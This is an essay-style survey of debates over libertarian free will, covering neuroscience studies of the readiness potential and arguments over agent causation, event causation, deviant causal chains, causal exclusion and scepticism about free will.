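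Many people concluded that the brain begins an action before the person decides on it. If that were true of Leo, his conscious decision would come too late to settle anything. But the experiment doesn't show that the build-up made the movement inevitable. Libet's team averaged many recordings, lining them up at the moment of movement, so a build-up that led to no movement would not have appeared in the results. Libet thought that people could still veto the movement in the last fraction of a second. The volunteers were also choosing only when to move, and had no reason to prefer one moment to another.

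Balaguer thinks a later study by John-Dylan Haynes is harder to answer, because it concerns which option people choose. Haynes asked people to decide at some point whether to press a left or a right button. In brain scans, activity 7 to 10 seconds before the conscious decision predicted the choice. The predictions were right at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

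Balaguer suggests that about a fifth of the subjects had unconsciously formed a plan to press one button, much as people told not to think about chess find themselves thinking about it. If the scans predicted those choices perfectly and the rest only by chance, the overall accuracy would be

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

This fits where the activity occurred, in regions associated with forming and storing plans. If so, most of the choices could have been wholly undetermined.

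The same figure could also arise if the earlier activity made one button slightly more likely in *every* choice, giving it a probability of 0.6. None of the choices would then have been free of outside influence in the way Balaguer requires. The scans may also have missed activity that would have allowed better predictions. So Balaguer is right that the study doesn't show the choices were determined, but it gives no particular support to his view that most of them weren't.

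### Waiting for a fluctuation

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. They modelled activity in the motor areas as a quantity *x* that changes in small steps:

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*

*I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls the activity *x* back down, and ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step and scaled by *c*. The person moves when *x* crosses a threshold. Without the noise, *x* would level off at *I*/*k*, just below the threshold, so only a random fluctuation can carry it across.

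The average activity before many movements rises slowly because we have picked out the occasions when the fluctuations happened to be going up, so the start of the rise isn't the start of a decision. According to *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States*, the model fits recordings of spontaneous movements well.

The model also predicted that people would respond faster to an interruption if the background activity was already close to the threshold. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes how Schurger's team tested this by sometimes interrupting people with a sound and having them press a button at once. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up like the readiness potential, even though nobody could have been preparing for a sound they didn't expect. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*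 reports that, on this model, the decision to move comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That is close to when people say they became aware of deciding, so most of Libet's gap disappears.

This helps libertarians against Libet, but it doesn't show that any movement was undetermined. The random numbers in the model stand for whatever the model leaves out, and a computer can run the model with numbers from a deterministic program. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, adds that real neural noise is correlated over time, so its level now depends partly on its level a moment ago.

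Other results suggest that more than noise is involved. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip a tedious wait for a visual target, either when they chose to or when told to. As a skip approached, brain activity became more uniform across trials, especially when people chose the moment themselves. This suggests a consistent process of preparation. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* likewise describes activity that builds up in sensory, association and motor areas several seconds before people move of their own accord.

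Even if the fluctuations were fundamentally random, libertarians might not want them. The person's reasons explain why she moves at some point, but a fluctuation unrelated to those reasons determines when. This is harmless when one moment is as good as another. But if a similar fluctuation determined whether Leo told the truth, the outcome would look like the luck that critics complain about.

### Choices that matter

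In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with deliberate ones. They showed people pairs of charities and asked them to pick one by pressing a key. In the deliberate trials, the chosen charity could receive a real donation of $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, both charities would receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. The movements were the same in both kinds of trial, but the researchers found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices and not before the deliberate ones.

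So we can't assume that Libet's results apply to decisions like Leo's. But this doesn't help libertarians much. Maoz's team suggested that the difference arises because random fluctuations drive arbitrary choices and not deliberate ones. If they are right, the best evidence of randomness comes from choices that nobody cares about, and we have less evidence of it in decisions like Leo's. Still, a missing readiness potential doesn't show that the deliberate choices were determined, since noise elsewhere in the brain could have affected them.

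Ralph's decision falls between the two, since it matters to him but he has to pick without finding either option better. To test Balaguer's view, researchers would need to study choices like that, and they would still have trouble telling chance from causes they had not measured.

### Does choosing feel undetermined?

Some libertarians think our own experience gives us better evidence. C. A. Campbell and O'Connor both argued that the experience of deciding and acting supports the kind of indeterminism their accounts need. When Leo hesitates between being honest and lying, both options seem open to him, and the choice seems to be up to him.

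Nida-Rümelin takes the experience of raising an arm largely at face value, as an experience of being a cause in a way that isn't just events causing events. Horgan is more cautious. He agrees that we don't experience our actions as effects of our mental states, but he distinguishes this from experiencing them as *not* being such effects. He doubts introspection can tell us whether our experience could be accurate in a deterministic world.

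Studies of how people describe their own choices give mixed results. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2004) asked students to recall a difficult choice after which they had thought "I could have chosen otherwise". About a third said they meant that they could have done so even if everything at that moment had been the same. Nearly two thirds said they meant only that they could have done so if something had been different, such as what came to mind. Oisín Deery, Matt Bedke and Shaun Nichols (2013) found nearly the opposite. Their participants described the experience of being able to choose otherwise as incompatible with determinism, whether the choice was real or imagined, and whether or not it was morally significant.

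People's answers evidently depend on how researchers phrase the question. They may have no definite view about determinism until asked, and may then work one out instead of reporting what they felt. Even if everyone felt undetermined, the feeling would be evidence of indeterminism only if it were reliable.

Many philosophers find it incredible that how a choice feels could be evidence that it is undetermined. If Leo's decision is undetermined, the laws of physics, chemistry and biology must allow it to be, and it is hard to see how he could learn this from how the choice feels. Balaguer compares it to using intuition to find out how many planets orbit Alpha Centauri.

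The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we can sometimes learn about the laws of nature from experience. If you experience yourself falling, and you really are falling, the laws can't rule out falling. So there is no general objection to drawing conclusions about the laws from experience, and the critic has to explain what is wrong with doing so in the case of choice.

The feeling of falling seems to be better evidence of a fall than the feeling that our options are open is of indeterminism. People who are falling usually feel different from people who are standing still. But suppose that Leo's brain were deterministic and otherwise worked as it does now. He would still not know what he was going to decide, would still consider both options, and would presumably still feel that both were open. If the feeling is just as likely whether or not his decision is determined, it can't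 help us tell which it is. A libertarian could answer that a determined Leo would feel different, but she would need a reason to think so, and nobody has been able to compare the two.

A more modest argument starts from the experience of acting *freely*, without claiming that we experience indeterminism. If we are entitled to trust that experience, and philosophical arguments show that freedom requires indeterminism, we can infer that some of our choices are undetermined. But a compatibilist can trust the same experience and deny that freedom requires indeterminism. Someone who accepts that requirement has a new reason to doubt the experience, because its accuracy then depends on facts about the brain that nobody has established.

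Van Inwagen argues from moral responsibility instead. He thinks we know that people are sometimes responsible for what they do, and that responsibility requires free will. Since he also thinks free will requires indeterminism, he concludes that determinism is false. Balaguer objects that each premise may seem plausible alone, but we can't have good reason to believe all of them together. If we learned that responsibility depends on an unresolved question about subatomic physics, we should become less sure that anyone is responsible, rather than more confident that the physics is indeterministic.

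## Can agency be built out of events?

Event-causal libertarianism seems safer for a reductive naturalist than agent-causal libertarianism. It requires indeterminism, which physics may provide, but it needs only the kinds of causes that compatibilists already use. However, it also depends on agency reductionism, the view that a person's acting consists in events causing other events, and even Franklin isn't sure that this view is true. If it is false, event-causal libertarianism faces a serious problem whatever physicists discover about chance.

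### The unnerved climber

Event-causal libertarians rely on the causal theory of action, which Velleman called the standard story and whose modern form comes from Donald Davidson. Suppose a man saws his piano in half because he wants to throw it out of the window and believes that cutting it up will help. His desire and belief show why sawing the piano appealed to him, and on Davidson's theory they also cause him to do it. Because it is caused in this way, the sawing counts as something he does rather than something that happens to him. The theory explains action through desires and beliefs, without a mysterious act of will.

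But, as with the accomplice who dropped his cigarette, the desires and beliefs must cause the action in the right way. Davidson, in *Freedom to Act* (1973), imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. They gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, yet he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

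A causal chain can also deviate after the action. In Daniel Bennett's example, a gunman misses the man he wants to kill by a wide margin, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman fired the gun intentionally, whereas the climber performed no action. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, follows John Bishop in calling the climber's case *basic deviance*, because the chain deviates between the climber's mental states and the simplest action he might have performed. Basic deviance should worry Franklin, who locates freedom in basic actions such as decisions.

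Philosophers have tried several ways of excluding the climber:

- **Add an intention.** We could require the climber to intend to let go. But he might form that intention and then be so shaken by it that his hands slip before he carries it out.
- **Add a plan.** We could require events to go as the person planned. But almost everything we do departs slightly from our plans, as Keil points out, and plans leave out most of the details.
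- **Ask the neuroscientists.** Alvin Goldman thought that philosophers could leave it to physiologists to describe the normal route from desire to action. Keil replies that no process in the brain is deviant in itself. Similarly, a drug's side effects differ from its main effects only because nobody wanted them.

In a cleverer version of the third idea, Mele imagines agents whose motor systems shut down whenever something interferes with the normal guidance of their muscles. The climber's accident could not happen to them, but Mele leaves open whether humans work like that.

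Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is for attitudes to cause an action. He thought a complete answer would give us a strict law about when people act, and that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Until we have detailed laws, he wrote, talk of causes is "a cloak for ignorance". He still believed that the freedom to act is a causal power. In "Intending" (1978), he called his reduction "not definitional but ontological". He meant that we can't define acting with an intention in terms of desires, beliefs and causes, but nothing else needs to exist for someone to act with one.

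The problem of deviant causation also arises where agency isn't involved. Clarke describes a wizard who realises that some water could dissolve the sugar next to it, and is provoked into dissolving the sugar himself. The water's disposition to dissolve sugar has then helped to cause the sugar to dissolve, but the water didn't dissolve it. So deviance is no special evidence that *people* are more than the events in them, though it might still be evidence that things in general are irreducible causes. John Hyman, who noticed the same parallel, thinks that causation by substances and causation by events probably depend on each other.

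Agent-causal theorists don't entirely escape the problem of deviant causation either. On O'Connor's theory, Leo causes his intention to tell the truth, but the intention might then make him so nervous that he blurts the truth out. O'Connor also has to require that the intention lead to the speech in the right way. His advantage is that no chain of events has to produce the intention, so none can go wrong when Leo decides.

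In *The libertarian predicament*, van Miltenburg and Ometto (2019) suggest that the causal theory may be biased towards compatibilism. They think libertarians would do better to insist, as Steward does, that intentional action itself requires indeterminism, instead of adding indeterminism to a theory that works without it. They find recent agent-causal accounts promising, but argue that these currently have problems similar to those of event-causal accounts.

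### "It ain't me"

Suppose someone solves the problem of deviance. Leo's reasons then cause his decision in exactly the right way, and we can say what that way is. Franklin's "It Ain't Me" argument would still apply, because it concerns whether *Leo* has determined anything. Franklin, in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, Then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist*, gives the argument in five steps, which we can apply to Leo:

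1. Leo determines his decision for himself only if he adjudicates between his motives for and against it, and causes the decision on that basis.
2. If certain states and events play these two causal roles, Leo plays them only if he is identical to some or all of those states and events.
3. Leo is not identical to any state or event, or to any set of them.
4. So if states and events play these roles, Leo doesn't determine his decision for himself.
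5. So if Leo does determine his decision for himself, then he, and not merely states and events, causes it.

The first step favors agent causation less than it seems to. Franklin takes the idea of an agent who stands back from his motives and directs what happens from Velleman and Michael Bratman, who both think that events can do the directing. He also leaves open what adjudicating involves. It might be reflecting on one's reasons, weighing what one values, or forming a desire about which desire to act on.

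Someone who gives in to temptation seems to be a counterexample, since he may act freely without adjudicating. Franklin replies that such a person acts freely only if he could have adjudicated and acted on the result. Agent causation would then have to be possible whenever someone acts freely, even if it doesn't always occur.

The five steps don't mention determinism. Pereboom's argument depends on reasons that leave the decision open, whereas Franklin's would work just as well if Leo's reasons had made honesty inevitable. His argument is therefore as much a problem for compatibilists as for libertarians, and he concludes that both have the same reason to become agent-causalists. He thinks an agent-causal libertarian must also prove that indeterminism increases control and that free will requires this increase. *Supporting an agent-causal libertarian account of free will* (Taggart 2025) presents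 a variant of Franklin's argument on the libertarian side.

Reductionists have two main replies. One is to deny the third step and say that Leo *is* his mental states, or some of them. This is close to Hume's view of the self as a bundle of perceptions. If Leo's mental states cause the decision, Leo causes it, because he is nothing more than those states. But it is hard to say which states are essential to him. Leo would surely still be Leo if he had never cared about keeping his job. And his wish to lie and his wish to be honest are equally part of the bundle, so we still need to know which part of it judges between them.

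The other way out is to deny the second step. Leo may be *identified* with some of his attitudes without being identical to any of them, so that when they play his role, he counts as playing it. Velleman's desire to act on the best reasons is supposed to work like this. Gary Watson, who had proposed an early theory of this kind, later said he had no idea what an illuminating account of identification would be. In 2016 Franklin believed that the more recent accounts failed too.

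He discusses a third response in his book, which is to deny that free will or responsibility requires self-determination. According to Clarke, Franklin rejects this response as contrary to our experience. But our experience of deciding could show at most that we determine our own decisions, and could hardly show that responsibility requires this.

By 2018 Franklin was more cautious. In *The Limits of Event-Causal Libertarianism*, he argues that none of the three responses obviously fails or obviously succeeds. It is therefore uncertain whether event-causal libertarianism is tenable, and the same is true of any compatibilist theory that depends on this reduction.

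### How a committee decides

Clarke thinks Franklin has overlooked a better response. Franklin assumes that if events play Leo's role, some of them must stand in for him. But a committee can approve a budget without being identical to its members' votes, and without any single vote standing in for it. The committee approves the budget because those votes, cast under its rules, together constitute its approval.

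In the same way, Leo's determining what he does may consist of his noticing his reasons, comparing them and coming to have an intention. None of these events has to play the role of Leo. The process could also vary between occasions, so we needn't look for one special desire that is present whenever he decides. Clarke adds that things made up of other things are just as real as their parts, so Leo's decision is no less real than the committee's approval.

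This seems to defeat the second step of Franklin's argument, because something can play a role by way of events without being identical to any of them. But we know the rules that turn votes into a committee's decision, and nobody can state the corresponding rules for Leo. A kleptomaniac's stealing is a process in which mental events cause one another and lead to an act, but it isn't self-determination. Clarke has shown that events *could* make up self-determination, but a reductive naturalist would also like to know which events do.

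### Reduction and constitution

Clarke can admit this ignorance because his claim is weaker than a reduction. To reduce substance causation to event causation, we would need something like this formula:

*A substance causes an effect just when some event involving that substance causes it.*

The two halves of the formula would have to mean the same thing, and the second would have to explain the first. In each case, the substance's causing the effect would also have to consist in the event's causing it. The formula plainly counts too much as human action, because an event in the climber caused his hold to loosen, yet he performed no action. A better formula would need to exclude such deviant causal chains.

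Constitution, which Clarke calls *realisation*, requires only that each exercise of agency consist wholly in events causing other events. It doesn't require a formula that covers every case. Similarly, you can pay for a coffee by handing over coins, tapping a card or signing a cheque. Each payment consists wholly in some such transaction in its setting, but nobody could define paying by listing hand movements.

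In *Natural Agency* (1989), Bishop argued that agent causation is irreducible as a concept but not in reality. We can't translate "Leo decided" into talk of events in him, but events in him are enough to make it true. Bishop held this even though he thought he could solve the problem of deviance. As Clarke explains, Bishop took his solution to describe agency only in worlds where everything is natural. Agents in other possible worlds might act quite differently, so even a correct account of human agency wouldn't tell us what "agency" means.

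The distinction matters for the scope of Pereboom's disappearing agent argument. He directs it at libertarians who think that all causation is event causation, and at those who call Leo a cause but reduce his causing to causation by events. He doesn't claim that it works against someone who says that Leo causes his decision as a substance, and that his causing is wholly constituted by causation by events but not reduced to it. Such a person rejects the thesis Pereboom set out to attack, that all causation is event causation. In a note, he says he is undecided whether the argument also defeats her view.

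This concession is surprising, because Clarke had supposed that Pereboom was demanding agent causation that isn't constituted by anything else, and had remarked that it would be interesting to learn otherwise. Suppose again that Leo's motives are equally strong. None of the events that constitute his causing the decision settles whether he tells the truth or lies, which is the complaint Pereboom raised against the reductive view. If the agent constituted by those events nevertheless settles it, an event-causal libertarian can escape the argument by giving up a reduction that she probably couldn't have completed anyway. If the constituted agent doesn't settle it, Pereboom must ask for an agent whose causing is more than events, and he thinks physics gives us good reason not to believe in such an agent.

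Pereboom's work on the mind offers some support for the exemption. He argues there that mental powers are made up of physical powers without being identical to them, so Leo's power might settle what none of its components settles. But the distinction he draws is slight. One of the views he thinks the argument defeats, for which he cites Bishop, is that only causal relations between events make it true that an agent did something. Clarke cites the same book by Bishop for the idea that events wholly realise agent causation, which sounds much like the view Pereboom exempts.

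Whether all causes are events is a separate question from whether agents reduce to events. Martinez (2023), in *Causal pluralism*, borrows Kim's account of an event as a thing's having a property at a time. If Leo has an irreducible power to cause decisions, his exercising it at noon is an event, and Martinez proposes that this event could cause his free action. Every cause would then be an event, but Leo's role would not reduce to that of his reasons. O'Connor could object that Leo's exercising the power just *is* his causing the intention, so it can't also be a cause of that intention. Still, a reductive naturalist has to ask what a theory's events consist in, not just whether all its causes are events.

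### Are mental events any safer?

Kim directed his exclusion argument at mental events before anyone applied it to agents such as Leo. Suppose that Leo's recognising the reasons for honesty depends on a pattern of firing in his brain, and that this pattern gives his honest decision a probability of 0.6. If physical causes that fix a decision's probability exclude all other causes, Leo's recognising those reasons plays no causal role in his decision.

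If the recognition *is* the pattern of firing, there is only one cause and the problem goes away. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, even though no strict law connects mental descriptions with physical ones. Event-causal libertarians can adopt this view, which gives them an advantage over agent-causal libertarians, who can't identify Leo with a physical event because Leo is a person.

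But identity may not be enough for the reductive naturalist. Fred Dretske imagined a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant, because only the pitch and loudness matter. Leo's recognition might similarly cause his decision through its electrical properties alone. His reasons would then cause what he does, but their content would make no difference. The naturalist can answer that, in human beings at least, having a thought with a certain content is itself a physical property of the brain. She would then need to explain in physical terms what makes a thought about one thing rather than another, which philosophers have found very hard to do.

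Nonreductive physicalists try to show that the mental cause and the physical cause don't compete. Stephen Yablo compares the mental and the physical with red and scarlet. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but that doesn't make its being red irrelevant, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Perhaps having a certain pattern of neural firing is likewise one way of recognising a reason.

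If this works for Leo's reasons, it can work for Leo too. Clarke suggests that being a certain process of event causation may be a way of being an instance of agent causation, in which case the process doesn't exclude the agent. O'Connor can't accept this suggestion, because he denies that Leo's causing his intention consists in anything that events do. So exclusion threatens any cause that is additional to the physical events, whether a person or a mental event, but it is much less of a threat to a person whose causing consists in those events.

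### Are there causes in fundamental physics?

Exclusion arguments assume that physical events are causes. In "On the Notion of Cause" (1913), Bertrand Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He pointed out that the laws of advanced physics are equations relating the state of a system at one time to its state at another. From the positions and velocities of the planets today, we can use Newton's laws to calculate where they will be next year or where they were last year. Nothing in the equations marks the earlier state as a cause and the later one as its effect.

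Russell also argued that an ordinary event can't guarantee its effect, because something else might intervene. If you put a penny in a machine to get a ticket, an earthquake might strike before the ticket comes out. To be sure of the effect, we would have to include in the cause everything nearby that could interfere, and the cause would then be so large and detailed that it would probably never occur twice.

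The second argument shouldn't trouble libertarians, who don't think causes have to guarantee their effects. The first is harder to avoid. Even in versions of quantum mechanics that treat the past and the future differently, such as those in which wavefunctions collapse at random, the laws only give probabilities for what a whole system will do next. They don't identify one event in Leo's brain as the cause of another. Hartry Field and John Norton are among the philosophers who have since developed Russell's doubts.

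Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that we need causes. People who buy life insurance from a certain company may live longer than average, but buying a policy won't lengthen your life. To know which actions are worth taking, we have to know what causes what, and correlations alone don't tell us. Her argument shows that we need causes to act sensibly, but not that fundamental physics contains any. Many philosophers therefore think that causation is real but appears only at a larger scale, or partly reflects how we describe things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes views on which one thing causes another only relative to a model of the situation or a choice of which states count as normal.

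If something like this is right, "Leo's reasons caused his decision" is no closer to fundamental physics than "Leo caused his decision". Both describe the world at a scale where it makes sense to talk about people. An event-causal libertarian can no longer claim that her kind of cause is the one physics uses. Kim's argument is also weaker, because if there are no causes at the physical level, they can't exclude causes at any other. (Pereboom's argument about coincidences survives, since it needs only physical probabilities.)

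But Russell's point is a bigger problem for O'Connor than for Franklin. Franklin could restate his theory as a claim about how the probability of Leo's decision depends on his mental states, although he would then have to explain why that sort of dependence amounts to control. O'Connor holds that causal production is a basic feature of the world, and if it isn't, his theory is false. A neo-Aristotelian can answer that the equations describe how things with powers behave and needn't mention the powers. That is a possible interpretation of physics, but we can't infer it from the equations alone.

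### What compatibilists and sceptics conclude

Compatibilists who accept the causal theory share its problems, but they don't also need indeterminism. Davidson held that, in a basic sense, someone is free to do something if all she needs to do it is the right beliefs and desires. He thought it usually doesn't matter whether she could have had those beliefs and desires. A libertarian persuaded by the Consequence Argument thinks it matters a great deal. The compatibilist will answer that if events can make up agency, they can do so in a deterministic world, and that if they can't, he can accept deterministic agent causation, as Markosian does.

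He may add that determinism was never people's real fear. *Reductionism, Agency and Free Will* cites Eddy Nahmias, who has long argued that ordinary people see reductionism as a much greater threat to their freedom than determinism. On Nahmias's view, people who reject free will in a deterministic world often assume that their neurons would bypass their beliefs and desires. But if those beliefs and desires consist of neural activity, the neurons don't bypass them. This may explain some people's worries, but it doesn't answer the Consequence Argument or the case of the goddess who planned Ernie's life.

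Pereboom draws the sceptical conclusion that we should not believe anyone has the free will needed to deserve blame just for having acted wrongly. He reaches it because he thinks that manipulation cases defeat compatibilism, that agents can't settle anything on an event-causal libertarian account, and that our best physical theories count against undetermined agent-causes. He doesn't infer that nobody acts or reject every kind of blame. On his view, we might still have good reason to confront a liar if doing so would make him more honest.

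Galen Strawson's scepticism is more radical. He argues that you do what you do because of the way you are, so to be truly responsible for your actions you would have to be responsible for the way you are. You could be responsible for that only if you had chosen it, but you would have chosen it because of the way you were before, and this series can't go back forever. If Strawson is right, it makes no difference to Leo's responsibility whether he or his reasons caused the decision, or whether anything determined it. Pereboom's scepticism depends partly on evidence. He thinks that undetermined agent-causes are possible and might give people the control they need, so if researchers found them in human brains, he would have to reconsider.
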